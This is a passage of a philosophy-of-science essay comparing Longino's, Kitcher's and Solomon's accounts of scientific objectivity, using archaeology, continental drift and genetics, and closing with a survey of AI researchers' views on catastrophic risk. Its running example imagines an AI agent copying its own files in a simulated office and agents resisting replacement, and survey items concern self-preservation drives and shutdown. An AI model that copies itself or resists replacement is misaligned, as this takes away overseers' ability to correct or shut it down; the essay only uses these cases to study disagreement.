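Even if all evidence depends on assumptions, people do not always find what they expect. Potter (2006), in *Feminism and Philosophy of Science*, describes an example studied by the philosopher Alison Wylie. In the 1960s the archaeologist W. A. Longacre examined broken pots from prehistoric villages in the American Southwest and found that painted designs differed between parts of a village. In more recent villages of the same kind, related women often made pots together and influenced one another's designs. Longacre therefore concluded that each part of the old village had housed an extended family in which daughters stayed with their mothers.

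Longacre assumed that the smallest elements of a design pass between people who work side by side. Margaret Hardin then studied living Mexican potters and found that these elements spread fastest and furthest, while potters in the same workshop shared the overall layout of a design. The potters Longacre studied might therefore have picked up their small elements from villages far away. Hardin's finding didn't depend on any view about prehistoric families. Wylie generally advises using assumptions that are well supported in their own field and don't depend on the hypothesis they are supposed to test. It also helps if several lines of evidence, each relying on different assumptions, support the same conclusion.

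The assumptions about early humans are harder, but not impossible, to check. Zihlman (2012) draws on primatologists' findings since the 1970s that female chimpanzees use tools, hunt and pass their skills on to the young. These findings weaken the assumption that a tool or a kill must have been the work of a male.

Living hunter-gatherers provide only limited evidence about prehistoric hunting. In 2023 Abigail Anderson and colleagues argued that women hunt in many of these societies, and a later paper disputed their findings, as Stewart-Williams recounts in *Is "Man the Hunter" a Myth?* The anthropologist Polly Wiessner, who has spent more than 40 years with such groups, takes a middle view in Noema's *The ‘Man The Hunter’ Myth Won’t Go Away*, saying that women provide most of the food and decide where the group lives, while men add meat. Even if everyone agreed about the present, they would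 need a further assumption to draw conclusions about the distant past. SAPIENS, an anthropology magazine, criticises defenders of man the hunter for arguing that men and women must have divided their work in the past because they do so now. The same criticism applies to anyone who infers that prehistoric women hunted from the fact that some women hunt today.

### The four norms

Hardin could correct Longacre because she knew something about potters that he did not. People rarely notice their own background assumptions, especially ones that everyone around them shares. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities. A community is objective to the extent that criticism from different points of view can change what its members believe. She calls her view critical contextual empiricism. It is empiricist because observation and experiment are still the grounds for a theory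 that are hardest to overturn, and contextual because what they support depends on background assumptions.

Such a community has to meet four norms:

1. Venues: there must be publicly recognised forums for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A field breaches this norm if its journals print new findings but never criticism of old ones.
2. Uptake: the community must do more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs must change over time in response to the criticism that goes on within it. A field that invites its critics to every conference, applauds them and carries on as before breaches this norm.
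3. Public standards: there must be publicly recognised standards for evaluating theories, hypotheses and observations, which critics can appeal to and can also criticise. Anthropologists would breach this norm if they rejected woman the gatherer because no digging sticks survive, but accepted man the hunter with no direct evidence of who hunted.
4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: any agreement must come from critical discussion in which all relevant perspectives are represented, and not from political or economic power or from shutting out dissenters. A university that refused to hire anyone who doubted man the hunter would breach this norm.

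Longino originally called the fourth norm "equality of intellectual authority" and added "tempered" in *The Fate of Knowledge*. She had already written in the 1990s that the norm imposes "duties of inclusion" and doesn't give everyone equal authority on every matter regardless of training or record. So it doesn't require giving a tourist's opinion of a chipped stone as much weight as that of someone who has spent thirty years making and testing stone tools. She explains in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that any perspective is presumed capable of contributing, but that people can lose equal standing if they fail to engage with criticism or respond to it.

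Kitcher agrees that letting the uninformed vote on scientific questions would be a disaster, but complains that Longino hardly explains how to prevent it. This is a serious gap, because the two sides in a dispute often disagree about who is qualified to take part.

### Knowledge without truth

Most philosophers think that people can only know what is true. Longino drops this requirement because scientists express much of what they know in models, such as sets of equations, diagrams and the wire and plastic models of DNA. A wire model is neither true nor false. In the 1990s, as Wray explains, she counted a model as knowledge if it agreed with what people can observe, it had survived criticism from a variety of perspectives, and people could use it successfully in practical projects.

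By 2002 Longino was writing about how well a representation conforms to the world, in the respects and to the degree that its users need. For example, a map of an underground railway can have all the distances wrong and still be a good guide to changing trains. But it would be a bad map if it put a station on the wrong line, even if its users agreed that it was correct.

One difference between Longino and the strong programme is that she denies that scientists accept a theory just because it suits their interests. A community can choose how to classify stone tools, but it can't then choose which class a particular stone belongs to. She also complains that sociologists study the criteria that do govern belief and neglect the ones that ought to. If a closed circle of anthropologists all believed in man the hunter and never let anyone question it, a sociologist might record this as the community's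 knowledge, but Longino would call it opinion.

According to Sample's *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* (2023), Longino considers whether Barnes and Bloor want more than a causal explanation of every belief. On her stronger reading of them, the explanation must not mention the belief's truth or the reasons for it. She can accept the demand for causes but not this further condition, because her norms would be pointless if reasons never changed anyone's mind.

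Sample also argues that Longino's norms depend on a form of political liberalism, although she defends them mainly as a way to gain knowledge. An Edinburgh sociologist could then ask why they are more than the customs of liberal societies. Longino's best reply is probably that open criticism finds mistakes, as Hardin's criticism did, and that people who aren't liberals can see this too.

### The exchange with Kitcher

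In the early 1990s Kitcher argued that Longino's account collapses into relativism. He took her to equate truth with what a community accepts after following the right procedures, which would leave her no principled way to say that such a community was wrong. Wray replies that she never defines truth or knowledge as agreement. She thinks people need to agree on some assumptions and categories before they can reason together.

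Wray is right about this, but a related problem remains. Suppose that two communities of anthropologists both meet the four norms, and that one settles on man the hunter and the other on woman the gatherer. If both theories fit the observations and are useful, Longino seems to have to call both knowledge. Kristen Intemann and Janet Kourany raise a similar objection on feminist grounds, which Conti Lorenzo (2020) discusses in *Is Helen Longino's Contextual Empiricism a Feminist Philosophy of Science?* The norms admit any theory whose supporters follow them, presumably including a sexist one. Conti Lorenzo denies that this is a weakness. Longino can also say that once the two communities know about each other, each has to answer the other's criticism, though she can't promise that they will end up agreeing.

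By 2002 Kitcher's and Longino's views were closer than their earlier dispute suggests. In *The Third Way*, Kitcher breaks the rival positions into separate claims. The table paraphrases the main ones. A dash means that a claim is not part of a position as he describes it.

| Claim | Sociologists of science | Kitcher in 1993 | Longino |
|---|---|---|---|
| By following reliable methods, scientists often reach the truth | doubtful | yes | yes, and also accurate models and maps |
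| Scientists accept statements as a result of dealing with other people | yes | yes | yes |
| These dealings stop them from reaching the truth | yes | no | no |
| Good method includes rules for these dealings | – | yes | yes |
| Scientists aim at a single, complete, true account of nature | – | roughly | no |
| The rules must ensure that different points of view get a hearing | – | – | yes |

Kitcher had given up the idea of a single complete account by then, so he and Longino still disagreed only about how far to take pluralism. Longino holds that good accounts of the same thing may be impossible to reconcile. Kitcher finds this obscure. Two maps of the earth can look incompatible because they use different projections, but a person can use both without contradiction, since each is accurate only in certain respects. Kitcher agrees with Longino if she just means that accounts are partial,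 but he can't tell what more she might mean.

Longino set out her disagreement with Kitcher in *Science and the Common Good*, a review of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. The book describes an ideal in which public deliberation guides what scientists study and how people use the results. Longino noted that this control does not extend to methods. Her own account leaves less room for separating methods from the choices the public guides, because values can affect what scientists take the data to show. She also contrasted his pluralism with a "more radical" kind, in which overlapping accounts of the same phenomena each meet a proper standard but contradict one another.

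In his *Reply to Helen Longino* (2002), Kitcher grants that scientists often accept theories that conflict. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, for example, electrons jumped between orbits in a way that contradicted the accepted theory of electromagnetism. But scientists usually treat such conflicts as problems to solve. Kitcher insists that all representations that really conform to nature are consistent with one another, and he asks Longino for one clear counterexample.

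Longino kept the stronger view. In 2006, with Stephen Kellert and C. Kenneth Waters, she argued that some phenomena require incompatible models. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she mentions a possible example from Margaret Morrison, who argued that physicists need several irreconcilable models of the atomic nucleus. In one model the nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and in another its particles move almost independently. Kitcher could still reply that each model is right in some respects, as with the maps. His demand for consistency also seems reasonable for human origins, because although hunting and gathering may both have mattered, they can't both have been the main cause of the same change.

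Kitcher also thinks Longino conflates two reasons for including more people in science. The first, which he calls the Millian problem after John Stuart Mill, is that a community may overlook the right hypothesis because it has excluded the people likely to think of it. Before the 1970s, primatologists who studied dominance looked mainly at aggression between males. When women entered the field in large numbers, they showed that apparently subordinate males could father many offspring by befriending females. The study of human origins had the same problem until someone proposed the "woman the gatherer" hypothesis.

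The other reason is the Interest problem, which arises when scientists' results are accurate but meet the needs of only some people. Medical researchers may do excellent work on the diseases of rich countries and neglect infections that kill huge numbers of people elsewhere. Correcting this neglect requires changes in the institutions that fund research, and a more varied group of hair-loss researchers would not help. Longino's fourth norm is better suited to the Millian problem, where a hypothesis is missing and the remedy is to bring people with relevantly different points of view into the research community.

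### Which critics deserve an answer

Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, shows that Longino gives conflicting advice about criticism of a community's goals. She thinks that these goals should be open to criticism and that members have to answer it, but also that members only need to attend to criticism that affects whether they reach their goals.

Lari's example is economics. Some feminist economists want the subject to cover everything people do to provide for one another, including unpaid housework and raising children, and to use methods such as long interviews. Most mainstream economists treat economics as a particular way of thinking, built on ideas such as rational choice and equilibrium, and interviews about housework would not help them with that. One of Longino's principles therefore allows mainstream economists to ignore the critics, and the other forbids it. They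 have mostly ignored them. In 1995 Julie Nelson challenged the definition of economics as the study of rational choice in a journal of the American Economic Association, but Lari found hardly any references to her paper in mainstream journals.

Lari's solution is to separate arguments about how to reach a goal from arguments about whether the goal is good. Critics have to take the goal for granted when arguing about means, but when arguing about the goal itself they can appeal to the purposes of science in general, such as providing useful knowledge and improving people's lives. Mainstream economists then owe the feminists an answer, though they could say that sociologists are better equipped for this research. A company that builds AI agents would likewise owe an answer to someone who says it shouldn't build them, even though the objection won't help its engineers build better ones.

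The duty to answer needs limits, because a company with a harmful product can keep paying for new objections to the evidence against it. One proposed revision of the norms uses lessons from medical research to deal with such manufactured doubt. It spells out three of the norms in more detail and gives a larger role to diversity of viewpoint. Lari also thinks that critics should stop repeating an objection once they have received an adequate response, and agrees with Kristina Rolin that responding should not fall unfairly on a few researchers.

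### Explaining beliefs and grading communities

Longino uses background assumptions to explain why people disagree, and her four norms to judge how well a community handles the disagreement. She holds that people can state the data, the assumptions and the hypothesis independently of one another, so we don't have to guess Ben's assumptions from his conclusion. We could ask Ada and Ben, before they heard about the experiment, whether they would trust a simulated office as a guide to a real one. If their answers predicted what each later concluded from the 12 runs, the assumption would explain part of their disagreement.

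Longino says less about how people come to hold their assumptions. The history of primatology suggests that a person's background affects what she notices, but we can't use it to predict who will believe what. For example, Richard Lee, one of the men who organised the 1966 conference "Man the Hunter", reported there that the !Kung people of the Kalahari got most of their food from plants.

We can learn even less about individuals from the four norms. Knowing that a field debates openly doesn't let us predict which side Ada will take. But the norms do imply that a community that follows them will correct more of its mistakes. Wray cites research by the sociologist Joseph Ben-David suggesting that decentralised university systems respond better to criticism and new ideas than centralised ones. But Kevin Zollman's mathematical models suggest that more communication can do harm. In these models,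 according to Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, groups in which everyone heard from everyone else were more likely to settle on the wrong theory than groups in which each member heard from only two neighbours. Later modellers found that this effect almost vanished in larger groups, or when one theory was clearly more promising. Solomon has a different objection, that Longino still relies on getting individuals to reason better.

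People can apply Longino's norms before they know who is right. Ben can ask today whether he has answered his critics, but he may have to wait years to learn whether he meets Kitcher's External Standard.

In an unsettled dispute, Longino would expect both sides to accept much of the same data but disagree about the assumptions that connect it to their conclusions. More data of the same kind should make little difference. After another thousand runs in the simulated office, Ada and Ben would know more precisely how often the agent copies its files, but they would still disagree about what this means for a real office. Evidence from real offices should have more effect. If Ben changed his mind after the extra simulated runs alone, then either we misidentified the assumption behind his view or Longino's explanation is wrong in his case.

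Longino would also expect the dispute to last longer if the two sides published in different places, used different standards or felt no duty to answer each other. If everyone came to agree with Ada only because people like Ben had lost their funding and left the field, Longino would not call the result knowledge, even if Ada was right.

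## Solomon and continental drift

Kitcher and Longino both expect scientists in a healthy community to eventually reason better, either because someone finds a better argument or because critics expose bad assumptions. Solomon thinks a community can choose a good theory even if hardly any of its members weigh the evidence fairly. She calls this view social empiricism, and one of her main examples is the long dispute about whether the continents move.

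In *Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes the observations that led to the idea that continents move. Mapmakers had noticed since the seventeenth century that the edges of the continents fit together like a jigsaw. In the nineteenth century palaeontologists found very similar fossil plants and animals on distant continents, and some of the rocks matched too. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess supposed that a single huge continent had broken up. Early in the twentieth century the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart.

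### Who took which side

Wegener could explain why rocks and fossils in South America matched those in southern Africa, and he had evidence from past climates. But he had no good account of what moved the continents, and his suggestion that rigid continents ploughed through the ocean floor seemed physically impossible. An impartial geologist in 1930 might well have been undecided.

Solomon points out that geologists tended to take sides on continental drift. Those who accepted it had often done fieldwork in the southern hemisphere, or were already looking for sideways movements of the continents to explain how mountains form. Those who rejected it followed a tradition going back to Charles Lyell, who explained the earth's features by gradual change. They played down the evidence for drift and took the physical arguments against it seriously. Many were impressed by the prestige and mathematical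 skill of Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who argued that drift could not happen.

Several of these influences acted on the British geologist Arthur Holmes. He had worked in the southern hemisphere and had heard a lecture by Bull, the president of the Geological Society of London, who thought that slow currents of rock inside the earth built the mountains. Holmes also studied radioactivity, which heats the earth from within, and drift offered a way for that heat to escape. He concluded that such currents of rock moved the continents. His 1944 textbook, *Principles of Physical Geology*, argued for this version of drift and became the standard one in English outside the United States. Many of the young British researchers who later helped develop plate tectonics had learned geology from it.

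On Solomon's account, Holmes gave extra weight to his own field, as scientists often do, and his readers were already biased towards drift. But she thinks the division of opinion was good for geology, because it kept people working on both sides of a question that nobody could yet settle.

### The order in which specialists changed their minds

In the 1960s geologists came to accept plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's outer shell consists of moving plates that carry the continents. The first new evidence came from volcanic rocks, which preserve the direction of the earth's magnetic field when they cooled. Researchers then found magnetic patterns around deep-sea ridges that made sense if new sea floor was forming at the ridges and moving outwards. Later, researchers measured the movement of the plates.

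Solomon finds that geologists tended to accept continental drift specialty by specialty. Researchers on the magnetism of ancient rocks came first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists (who study earthquakes), stratigraphers (who study layers of rock) and finally the geologists who worked on the continents. If one decisive argument had convinced everybody, we might expect all these groups to have changed their minds at about the same time. People accepted drift sooner when the new data were their own or came from their own specialty. Some of the scientists who resisted, including Maurice Ewing and Xavier Le Pichon, had produced results that at first seemed to count against it.

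How people heard about the evidence also mattered. Supporters of the theory showed prominent geologists striking pictures of the data at international conferences, nicknamed "roadshows". As more people accepted the theory, others felt pressure from colleagues or superiors to accept it too.

A rationalist could explain much of this order without mentioning bias. Specialists in ancient magnetism knew how far to trust the measurements, while a geologist who mapped mountains had to take the specialists' word and could reasonably wait. To separate the two explanations, we would need to find continental geologists who had learned the magnetic methods. The rationalist would expect them to have changed their minds almost as early as the specialists, whereas Solomon would expect many of them to have lagged behind because the data still weren't their own.

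By the end, plate tectonics had successes in every specialty. An oceanographer who overrated the evidence from the sea floor and a seismologist who overrated the evidence from earthquakes therefore chose the same theory. Solomon concludes that the community chose plate tectonics because it succeeded in every specialty, although no individual chose it for that reason.

Kitcher's compromise model ends differently, with people on both sides coming to recognise the same superior argument. Historians could compare the two accounts using the reasons geologists gave when they changed their minds. If Kitcher is right, those reasons should be much the same in every specialty, whereas if Solomon is right, oceanographers should have talked mainly about ridges and seismologists about earthquakes.

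### Decision vectors

Philosophers usually call influences like Holmes's attachment to his own research "biases" or "social factors". Solomon wanted a neutral term, so she calls anything that influences the direction of a scientist's choice a decision vector. The same vector can help science in one case and harm it in another. Rolin and Wray (2008), in *Social Empiricism and Science Policy*, illustrate this with the desire for fame, which might lead one scientist to meet higher standards and another to commit fraud.

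Solomon sorts decision vectors by their connection with empirical success. She counts a prediction, explanation or manipulation as an empirical success if it depends on how the world is. Wegener's explanation of the matching fossils was an empirical success even though he was wrong about how the continents moved. A theory's simplicity is not an empirical success, because it depends partly on what scientists find simple.

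A decision vector is empirical if it causes people to prefer theories with empirical success, even if it is also a bias. The vividness of data is an empirical vector because a person who prefers a theory with vivid data is at least choosing a theory with some data. Other examples are a preference for theories that make new predictions and a scientist's partiality for her own results.

All other decision vectors are non-empirical. They include pride, ideology, competitiveness, peer pressure, deference to authority, and a liking for elegant theories. Solomon even lists a scientist's birth order, and she thinks there are probably between 50 and 100 types of vector altogether (Roy 2022, *A Brief Exposition of Miriam Solomon's Social Empiricism*).

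### When scientists should agree

In her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*, Solomon gives three conditions for appropriate disagreement:

1. Each theory that people are pursuing has some empirical success.
2. Empirical vectors favour the theories in proportion to their empirical successes.
3. An equal number of non-empirical vectors favours each theory.

Suppose one theory has six empirical successes and its rival has three different ones. Twice as many empirical vectors should then favour the first theory, perhaps four against two. If three non-empirical vectors favour each theory, the totals are seven and five, which leaves the weaker theory enough support for people to go on developing it. The idea seems to be that pride and prestige should cancel out, so that differences in success determine how the community divides its effort. This doesn't mean that the same number of people should work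 on each theory.

Consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes available in the field. All the empirical vectors then favour that theory, because nobody is working successfully on anything else. The non-empirical vectors no longer need to balance, and more of them usually come to favour that theory as the old ones fade.

A consensus should end if a new theory achieves something that the accepted theory can't. One of Solomon's examples is the treatment of stomach ulcers. Doctors used to blame most ulcers on stress and too much acid, but in the 1980s researchers found that a bacterium often caused them and that antibiotics could cure them.

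Under these rules, people can reach an acceptable consensus for poor reasons. Around 1930 physicists settled on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance is a basic feature of nature. Solomon discusses James Cushing's argument that this was a historical accident. Physicists in Copenhagen had great authority, and Louis de Broglie had made a needlessly weak case for a rival theory in which everything has a cause. David Bohm later worked out a satisfactory theory of that kind, but physicists dismissed it on metaphysical and religious grounds, and even on political ones, because communists favoured causal theories.

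These decision vectors all favoured the Copenhagen side. But if the two theories predict the same observations, as Cushing argued, physicists lost no empirical successes by neglecting one of them. Solomon thinks this was luck, because rival theories usually succeed at different things.

### Counting the vectors in the drift dispute

Solomon judges a dispute by listing the decision vectors on each side and comparing the numbers. The table applies her definitions to influences she mentions in her article on drift before the 1960s. The article doesn't sort them into the two types, so the table's sorting is open to argument.

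| Position | Empirical vectors | Non-empirical vectors |
|---|---|---|
| For drift | Fieldwork in the southern hemisphere; Holmes's attachment to his own work on radioactivity | Bull's influence on Holmes; training from Holmes's textbook |
| Against drift | The weight people gave to physical evidence that continents could not move | Loyalty to Lyell's tradition; deference to Jeffreys |

Each side has two non-empirical vectors, so these are equal, as Solomon's third condition requires. It is harder to tell whether the empirical vectors are in proportion to success, because we would have to decide whether matching rocks and matching fossils are one success or two, and whether an argument against drift counts as a success for some other theory.

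The method also assumes that every vector has the same weight. If vector $i$ has strength $w_i$, the total influence in favour of a theory is the sum of the strengths of its vectors:

$$W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_m$$

Counting the vectors gives every $w_i$ the value 1, so $W$ equals the number of vectors, $m$. If Jeffreys's reputation swayed 200 geologists and Bull's lecture swayed only Holmes, the reputation and the lecture would still count once each.

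Better weights would have been hard to choose at the time, even though equal weights look like an obvious mistake. Bull's lecture influenced Holmes, who wrote the textbook that taught a generation. Someone who ignored the lecture because it had convinced only one man would have missed one of the more important influences in the dispute. When nobody knows which influences will matter most, equal weights at least stop people from choosing weights that suit their own side.

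The way the method divides influences into units is harder to defend. Geologists admired Jeffreys for his prestige and his mathematics. If we count these separately, the non-empirical vectors are three to two against drift, although nothing about the dispute has changed. Roy complains that Solomon gives no clear method for identifying vectors or arriving at a total of 50 to 100.

### The successes that genetics lost

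Solomon contrasts geology with genetics, where she thinks the decision vectors were too heavily on one side. By the 1920s Mendelian genetics, which explained heredity by genes on the chromosomes in a cell's nucleus, was becoming very successful in the United States and Britain. But it had a serious gap, because it could not explain how chromosomes could control the cell when an animal's skin and liver cells contain the same chromosomes and are still so different.

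Most Mendelians ignored or played down the question. Embryologists, who study how a fertilised egg develops into many kinds of cell, found Mendelian genetics of little use. Some biologists looked for answers in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, or in the cell's surroundings. This research was strongest in continental Europe, where embryology had a long tradition and conservative universities in France and Germany had little room for the new discipline of genetics. Americans also dominated genetics, and French biologists could hardly compete for attention in it, so they had a reason to work on something else.

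As in geology, people with mixed motives did useful work on the less popular side. Boris Ephrussi, who came from the French tradition, studied processes in the cytoplasm. His results were vital for understanding how cells regulate their genes, which eventually helped explain how cells with the same chromosomes can differ.

But the Mendelians had the support of American institutions, industry and the eugenics movement. The idea that the nucleus ruled the rest of the cell also had an ideological appeal, which the historian and philosopher Evelyn Fox Keller has documented. In the 1950s most geneticists came to agree that DNA was the cell's "master molecule", and they were slow to accept Ruth Sager's work on inheritance through the cytoplasm and Barbara McClintock's work on how genes affect one another. Tracy Sonneborn found a form of inheritance that depended on larger structures in the cell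 rather than on DNA. Solomon writes that geneticists have lost this work altogether, and no one can know how much other research was never done.

The master-molecule theory fails Solomon's test for consensus because it did not have all the empirical successes. So there is good reason to worry about agreement even when the popular theory is very successful. A geneticist in 1955 could truthfully have said that the case for DNA was getting stronger every year and still have been wrong to ignore Sager.

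The genetics case also shows the weakness of counting influences. The article names about four that favoured Mendelian genetics (institutions, industry, eugenics and ideology) and three that worked against it (embryologists' doubts, conservative universities and national competition). Four to three hardly seems lopsided. A fuller list might look more uneven, but the trouble may have been that the American influences were much stronger, and a method that weights all influences equally can't detect that.

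### No invisible hand

Economists speak of an "invisible hand" when people who pursue their own interests benefit everyone without meaning to, as Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists do. Solomon agrees that mixed motives can divide a community usefully, but she rejects what she calls an "invisible hand of reason" because she thinks nothing ensures a good division. In geology, influences happened to sustain work on both theories, but similar influences led geneticists to neglect valuable work. She therefore looks to funding agencies and other institutions to correct the balance.

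Solomon finds Kitcher and Longino too conservative because they still treat clear, unbiased thinking as the only thing that can make science go well. Kitcher expects argument to overwhelm bias by the end of a dispute, and the philosopher Ronald Giere gave a similar account of the revolution in geology. Solomon compares such views to an old advertisement that called Ivory soap 99 and 44/100 per cent pure. She thinks bias is often strong enough to defeat good reasoning, and that a community can succeed anyway.

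Solomon objects that Longino expects criticism to help by removing individuals' errors and biases. As Solomon acknowledges in a note, Longino doesn't expect criticism to free anyone's reasoning from values, so the objection is only partly fair. But Longino's norm of uptake does depend on people responding to their critics, whereas Solomon could approve of a community of stubborn people as long as their stubbornness was spread evenly over successful theories.

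### Did plate tectonics have all the successes?

Oreskes criticized Solomon's account in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008). She argued that Solomon had ignored many historians who were already looking for a position between those of the philosophers and the sociologists, and that perhaps no theory has ever met Solomon's standard for consensus, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as the ideal case.

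In *The Devil is in the (Historical) Details*, a seminar presentation on the paper, Wesloh says that by the 1960s plate tectonics could explain the similarities between continents, the data from the sea floor, the magnetism of continental rocks and much about earthquakes. But it had trouble with the structure and strength of the earth's interior, and with some unusual, long-lasting features of the continents. If plate tectonics had many successes but not all of them, Solomon's rule would seem to have required geologists to keep disagreeing.

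Solomon sometimes states the standard less strictly. Wesloh quotes a 1994 article in which she says that consensus is appropriate if the chosen theory has "greater empirical success". But her 2001 book allows consensus only in the "extreme case" where one theory has all the successes, so Oreskes was not simply misreading her. The less strict version would also undermine the contrast with genetics. Mendelian genetics probably had greater empirical success than its rivals, so Solomon could no longer object to geneticists agreeing on it.

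A better defence would be that a theory must have all the successes that any available theory has. An unexplained fact is then a problem for plate tectonics only if a rival theory explains it. If no theory could explain the odd features of the continents, those features gave geologists no reason to hold back from consensus. If the older view that continents stay in place did explain them, Oreskes's objection stands, and somebody should have kept working on that view.

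According to Wesloh, Solomon replies that she was proposing a standard for scientific rationality, not writing a history of ideas. She also says that the goal is scientific success rather than consensus. This makes it less worrying that few theories meet her standard, because a community can succeed without ever reaching an appropriate consensus. But it also makes plate tectonics a less useful example of how consensus ought to form.

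Oreskes also objects that a policy of supporting dissenters could reward whoever can spend the most on encouraging doubt. People who dissent from the mainstream are not always poor or neglected. Tobacco companies encouraged doubts about the link between smoking and cancer, and other groups have done the same with global warming.

Solomon answers that dissent is productive only if it leads to empirical successes that other theories lack. This excludes a campaign that produces only objections. The case is less clear when a company pays for real research and finds a minor success, such as a genetic factor in some cancers. Solomon's first condition might then entitle a rival theory to some attention, and her third would give it as many non-empirical vectors as the mainstream theory. Her best answer is that the mainstream theory can usually explain the minor success too. Wesloh asks how anyone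 could recognise productive dissent except in hindsight, and Solomon can only point to the successes a theory already has.

### What individuals still owe

Solomon's only rule for individual scientists is to work on a theory with some empirical success. Rolin and Wray think this rule is too lenient. They accept that bias sometimes helps a community by spreading its members over several theories. But it doesn't follow that scientists should be free to choose theories out of pride or deference, since these sometimes mislead a whole community, as Solomon admits.

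They prefer the philosopher Michael Williams's idea that a person is entitled to a belief by default, much as a defendant is innocent until proven guilty, but has to defend or revise it when someone gives a good reason to doubt it. This duty also covers some non-empirical vectors. A geologist who prefers a theory because it is simple can explain why simplicity matters, and others can disagree. If she finds that she prefers it only because her teacher did, she should consider whether another theory explains the same facts.

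Rolin and Wray also deny that a community can be responsible if none of its members is. They imagine a field in which everyone accepts a hypothesis but no one can say why it is better than its rivals. Hardly anyone would call this field rational. They compare a good community to a crew bringing a ship into harbour. Each member knows only part of what is needed but must be able to justify that part. In their view, dividing people among several theories isn't enough, because the groups may stop learning from one another unless they have to answer each other's challenges.

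Solomon could accept more of Rolin and Wray's argument than they suggest. She says she is denying only that clear thinking is enough, not recommending sloppy thinking. Holmes could have met Williams's requirement, because he had evidence for drift and an account of what might cause it, even if he gave too much weight to radioactivity. A scientist can defend a theory well and still prefer it because of where he happened to work. So Rolin and Wray are right that scientists should answer challenges, but we still need to explain why scientists who can all defend their views choose different theories.

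Their objection to Solomon's advice on policy is more damaging. To balance the non-empirical vectors, a funding agency would first have to find out what they are. Scientists seldom report them, and those with ties to an industry or a religious group may hide them. Solomon counts the religious beliefs of the captain of the *Beagle* among the influences on Darwin's acceptance of evolution. Even a historian has trouble establishing such an influence, and it's hard to see what an official could have done about it. Officials also have biases of their own, so there is no reason to expect better judgment from them than from scientists.

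Rolin and Wray add that an agency can support a neglected theory because the theory has some empirical success, without knowing whether its opponents are proud or deferential. If an agency wants more varied viewpoints, they suggest using rough, observable signs such as scientists' gender or ethnic background, though these don't guarantee different ideas.

Solomon acknowledges that identifying decision vectors is among the hardest problems for her account. She could say that an agency needs only a rough idea of how they are balanced. For example, an official in the 1950s could have noticed that research on the nucleus was getting nearly all the money and prestige in genetics, without knowing anyone's private motives. But the official could also have justified a grant to Sager on her results alone, as Rolin and Wray propose. Decision vectors therefore seem more useful for explaining a dispute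 than for managing one.

### Which side people take in an open dispute

Solomon says more than Kitcher or Longino about why particular people take particular sides. In an unsettled dispute, she would expect people's opinions to depend on their specialties, the evidence they have seen first-hand, and who trained them. If Ada had watched the AI agent copy its files, and Ben had read about it in a summary, this might explain part of their disagreement. The opinion of the most admired person in each one's field might also explain part of it. We could collect facts like these before asking either of them about AI risk, and then check whether the facts predicted their answers.

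She would also expect the same news to affect Ada and Ben differently. A result from Ben's own laboratory should move him more than an equally good result from a stranger's. If evidence of danger kept accumulating, she would expect the researchers who produced it to change their minds first, then people in neighbouring fields, and then those in distant ones. If people from every field instead changed their minds within a few weeks of reading the same argument, the dispute would fit Kitcher's pattern.

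Solomon's conditions for appropriate disagreement are harder to apply. No catastrophe has happened, and a forecast that one will or won't happen has no empirical success yet, but the theories behind the forecasts can have some. Ada's theory might correctly predict that agents in a new setting will resist being replaced, while Ben's might correctly predict that they resist much less often after training on data without stories about rebellious machines. If each theory could explain something that the other could not, Solomon would want people to keep working on both, even if most researchers agreed with Ada.

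## Surveys of AI researchers: a tool to be controlled or an agent that may not be

Surveys can show whether real researchers divide as Ada and Ben do, and whether their jobs and training predict which side they take. Among prominent experts, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has put it below 1%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find the beliefs behind such estimates.

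### Nine statements about AI

Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of the people on the list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn connections, and researchers from ERA:AI, an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that funded the survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from this fellowship.

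The questions came from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates asked AI experts about the standard arguments for existential risk. Field used Claude, an AI model, to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

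| Statement (shortened) | Share of all respondents who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
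| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

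The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, judging by the averages in their column, which are all whole numbers of sevenths. The industry averages are all whole numbers of fourteenths, which is consistent with a group of 14.

Academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. The industry researchers were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they agreed least that safety work wastes time. That second result is the opposite of what we would expect if earning a salary from AI made people dismiss worries about it.

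### Two clusters of beliefs

Respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which Field calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. These beliefs also varied with whether people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon gave the off-switch statement an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it built gave it 1.8.

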